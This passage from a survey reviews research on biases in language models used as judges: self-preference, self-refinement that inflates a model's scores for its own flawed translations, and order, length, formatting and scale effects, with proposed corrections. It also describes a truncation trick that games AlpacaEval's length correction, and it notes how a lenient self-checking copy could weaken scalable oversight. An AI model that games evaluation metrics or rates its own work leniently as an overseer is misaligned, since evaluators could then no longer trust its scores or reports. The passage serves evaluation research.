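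In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the judge's own wording from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 items for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on seven-point scales without being told which model had made each one. The selections still differed by model enough for a simple classifier to identify the right one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

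Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

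In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled as their own or as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six of them raised scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones.

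When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility. Popov's labels were less direct, because they only named a model family in the filename. Gemini scored its own texts 0.16 points higher when the filename named its family than when it named a rival. The difference for GPT and Claude was only about 0.02 points.

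These studies disagree partly because of averaging. Yang and colleagues found strong biases in individual models but almost none on average, and Roytburg and colleagues also found large positive and negative differences that mostly cancelled out in the average. The choice of pairs probably matters too. In Roytburg and colleagues' cases one answer is better, so a capable judge can decide on quality, whereas style can have more influence in Yang and colleagues' near-ties. When Chae and colleagues removed the models' wording, the self-preference disappeared. That would make sense if judges mainly respond to a familiar style, but it is a weak test of the perplexity explanation because none of the judges wrote the sentences they rated. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Popov measured perplexity, so familiarity remains an untested explanation for the biases they found.

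### When judges' scores feed back into a model

Self-preference could do more damage when a model uses its own scores to improve its work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind the résumé study) examined self-refinement, in which a model writes a text, criticises it and rewrites it. The model kept a new version only if it scored that version higher than the last.

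In the main experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba into English. Each translation started at 0 and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of -25. A graduate student scored 50 examples from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth. Over the ten rounds, the gap between GPT-4's scores for its own translations and the human scores grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points. Gemini's grew from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores showed no measurable improvement.

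One sentence was about four-month-old mice that had recovered from diabetes, but GPT-4's version was about four healthy rats that had developed it. After two rewrites, the mistake remained and the human score was still -11, but GPT-4 had raised its score for its own text from -11 to a perfect 0.

The gap can grow even if the model does not prefer its own text. The model keeps a rewrite only when it scores it higher than the previous version, so it tends to keep versions it overrates. A judge whose errors were random would do the same. This can also happen when a model picks the best of several attempts. With Llama 2 7B, the gap was 8.75 points for a single translation and 20.9 when the model picked the one it scored highest out of 32.

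Another experiment gives better evidence that the models' own style matters. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had the three LLMs paraphrase translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations too low relative to an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The paraphrases were worse by that metric, but the models overrated them.

The gap shrank and the translations improved when a separate model that could see the correct translation gave the feedback. Larger size also helped. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the smaller versions' bias kept growing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues did not train any model on its own scores, so any conclusion about training is an inference from these experiments.

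In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns from preferences or scores supplied by an AI. In constitutional AI, a version developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. An AI then uses such principles to choose between answers for further training. Panickssery and colleagues warn that a judge in such a system could reward models for resembling the judge.

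In RLAIF, the judge often compares two answers by the same model. If that model is also the judge, a preference for its own text over other models' would not favour either answer, but a preference for familiar text could, because one answer may be more typical of the model than the other. Repeated over many rounds of training, this could make the model's writing more uniform, a form of the "self-reinforcement" that Liu and colleagues warned about in the G-Eval paper. The labelling effect suggests a simple precaution for the revision step of constitutional AI, which is not to tell the model that the answer is its own. Chae and colleagues note that researchers still have to test whether hiding authorship reliably removes the bias.

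Self-preference could be a problem for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, often with the help of other AI systems. If one copy of a model checks another, it could be too lenient. But Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that lack of ability is often the bigger problem. On the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong, it gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 43%. Having it check only other models' work would avoid the 19-point difference, but it would still often accept wrong answers to questions it cannot solve.

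## Effects of order, length, style and scale, and attempts to correct them

Other biases are easier to test than self-preference, because a researcher can swap the order of two answers, pad one of them or renumber the scale, and see whether the verdict changes when it should not.

### Order

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter in 85% of cases, while two human voters agreed in 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

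GPT-4's slightly higher figure does not make it a better judge than a person. If each person picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, two people agree in 82% of cases, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a person in 90%. GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on the chatbots being compared, ranging from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

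When two answers are close in quality, their order can decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice and showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, swapped the order of ChatGPT's and Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions. The swap changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions (46%) and ChatGPT's on 66 (82.5%), although the prompt for both judges included an instruction to ignore the order. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. ChatGPT favoured the second answer here, but GPT-3.5, the model behind it,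 favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test, so the direction of the bias may depend on the prompt.

Both teams recommend judging every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise call a tie. Wang and colleagues have the judge write an explanation before scoring, repeat this three times per order, and average the scores from both orders. With these changes, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%. Sampling six times in one order, at the same cost, reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from the explanations and the repetition.

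Order still affects newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the result in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), on 21 of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

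Soumik (2026) tested the five models in the table below in 2025 and, in *Judging the Judges*, calls their position bias negligible. However, he measured it on pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also declared ties between identical answers, but they had strong position biases when the answers were only similar.

Soumik also tested judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differ. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched human votes on MT-Bench and the correct answers on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other only looks appealing.

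| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The rule helped slightly on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, but the scoring explains much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so some of the extra ties were correct. On LLMBar every tie counts as an error. If a judge reverses its verdict on 20% of the pairs, a single pass gets about half of those right, while the rule calls them all ties and gets none right. Accuracy then falls by about 10 points, even though the judge is no worse at telling good answers from bad.

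### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

Longer answers also did well on AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers their answers to those of a baseline model on 805 requests. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo itself, so its normal answers score 50%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that this score rose to 64.3% when they asked the model for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

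Their correction estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the chatbot's answer) = logistic(M + D + L),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. M stands for the general difference between the chatbot and the baseline, and D adjusts it for the difficulty of the request. L is the effect of length:

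L = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences).

The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each chatbot. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. To get the length-controlled score, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all requests.

In an invented example, M + D is -0.4 for one request, and L is 0.5 because the chatbot's answer is long. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.1), or 52%. If both answers were the same length, L would be 0 and the chance would be logistic(-0.4), or 40%.

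With this correction, the baseline's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three instructions. For the 38 chatbots on both lists, the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some chatbots changed rank considerably, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers and rose 20 places.

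The length correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%. A more basic objection is that the method removes any advantage of length, even when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information.

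Soumik tried to separate a preference for length from a preference for content. He used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts, and 25 in which one answer was a complete text and the other was roughly the first 40% of it. His bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. On the expanded answers, it was 0.44 for Llama 3.3, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the five judges preferred the complete text at least 88% of the time. A length correction that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

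Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features to the regression in the same way, and mention self-preference as another known bias. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the data too limited to tell whether this was bias.

### Style

A judge may also let style outweigh accuracy. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, language and factual errors. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Human and LLM judges compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, where a version rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. The table shows five of the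 versions.

| Version | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both LLM judges rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. They also rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical ones, while the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers. The prompt included an instruction to consider the level of detail, which partly justifies the low ratings for short answers but not the high ratings for answers with major errors.

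To correct for this, Wu and Aji ask about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, much as G-Eval has a prompt for each criterion. With separate questions, GPT-4's accuracy ratings were 1158 for the short correct answers, 993 for those with several minor errors and 794 for those with major ones. The ungrammatical answers were factually correct but still received only 1018 for accuracy, so GPT-4 did not fully separate accuracy from language.

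Layout also affects newer judges' choices. Soumik had five judges compare 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. To check whether markdown just made the texts easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83%, Llama 3.3 in 73% and GPT-4o in 53%.

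The human figure is rough, since one of the two annotators was Soumik himself and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so they may have been responding partly to a real advantage of lists and headings. Still, the gap for the two Gemini models is too large for the small sample to explain easily.

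Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced their preference for markdown. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the same instruction raised GPT-4o's length bias from -0.04 to 0.26. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) built CoBBLEr, a benchmark that tests LLM judges for several such cognitive biases. Besides the effects of order and length, it tests whether irrelevant statements in the prompt sway the judge, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers.

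### Scale

Pointwise scoring avoids order effects, but judges use numerical scales unevenly. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate SummEval's summaries from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers such as 90 and 95, and very few were below 60.

GPT-4 agreed best with the experts on a scale from 1 to 10, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.383 on a scale from 1 to 100. Averaging ten samples on the five-point scale, a method similar to G-Eval's weighting, gave 0.397. A single answer on the ten-point scale was therefore slightly more accurate and took less computation.

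GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Its repeated ratings of the same summaries had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587, below the 0.659 among human annotators. When it rated all four criteria in one answer, the first score strongly influenced the next. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. GPT-4's ratings also followed perplexity more closely than the experts' did, which fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference.

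Stureborg and colleagues recommend using a ten-point scale, scoring one criterion per prompt, setting the temperature to zero and asking for the score without reasoning first. On a separate dataset, these settings beat their own version of G-Eval for news and chat summaries. The advice against reasoning conflicts with the results of Chiang and Lee and of Wang and colleagues, whose judges did better when they explained before scoring. The best choice probably depends on the model and the task. In Soumik's study, reasoning first raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 83.5%.

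In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow the descriptions on a scale or the numbers attached to them. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, and kept the criteria the same. They converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match the score it gave on the original scale.

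Judges do not always repeat their own scores even on an unchanged scale, so Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the reversal as

Δ = A(normal, normal again) − A(normal, reversed),

where A is the share of texts that receive the same score in both runs. Δ was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and above their margin of 2 percentage points in 30. On SummEval, Google's Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores on the normal scale but only 80.8% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The effect was usually smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the article.

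These figures measure a judge's agreement with itself, not with people. Few evaluators would make 1 the best score, so the effect may be small in ordinary use. But the result shows that a judge's score partly reflects how it tends to use numbers.

Kim and colleagues propose averaging the scores from a normal run and a reversed run. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single run. However, averaging any two runs removes some noise. When they compared the method with averaging two normal runs or two reversed runs, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 cases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the second run rather than the reversal.

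### Panels and fine-tuned judges

An evaluator can also combine several judges instead of correcting one. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed panels of models from different families, so that one model's peculiar preferences count for less. They tested this partly against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and Soumik cites their work as evidence that diverse panels make judgments more reliable. Every panel member must be called, so a panel saves money only if its members are much cheaper than the judge they replace.

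A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with human voters in 83% to 87% of cases without ties, but with one another in 94% to 96%. If three judges each agreed with people 85% of the time and their errors were independent, any two would agree with each other in about 75% of cases, and a majority vote would match people in 94%. If each pair instead agreed in 95% of cases, all three would agree in 92.5%. The majority would then overrule any one judge in only 2.5% of cases on average, so it could match people in at most 87.5%.

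Some of these shared errors may be the human voters' mistakes, since three good judges will all disagree with a careless vote. Wu and Aji's results have the same ambiguity. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed moderately with each other, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their kappas with people were only 0.09 to 0.14. The crowd workers and experts also agreed poorly with each other, at 0.08. Soumik cites more direct evidence against panels from Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that adding judges to a multi-agent system can amplify some biases. Panels probably work better against a preference peculiar to one model than against one that most models share, such as the preference for markdown.

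Another option is to fine-tune a model as a judge. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on votes from Chatbot Arena and reported promising early results. *FairJudge* (2026) lists later examples, including PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus. Training can also target known biases. Soumik cites OffsetBias (Park and colleagues, 2024), which reduced a judge's biases with training data designed for that purpose.

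The main doubt about fine-tuned judges is whether they work outside the tasks they were trained on. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) conclude that these judges are "task-specific classifiers". Soumik raises the same concern about unfamiliar subjects.

General models have become much better judges without special training. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of answers in which only one is correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 57% of cases, barely better than guessing, even though the prompt told it to write its own answer first. In Kim and colleagues' study, four open models reached 82% to 88% on JudgeBench with a different prompt. A fine-tuned judge built on an older model may therefore soon do worse than a newer general model, even on the tasks it was trained for.
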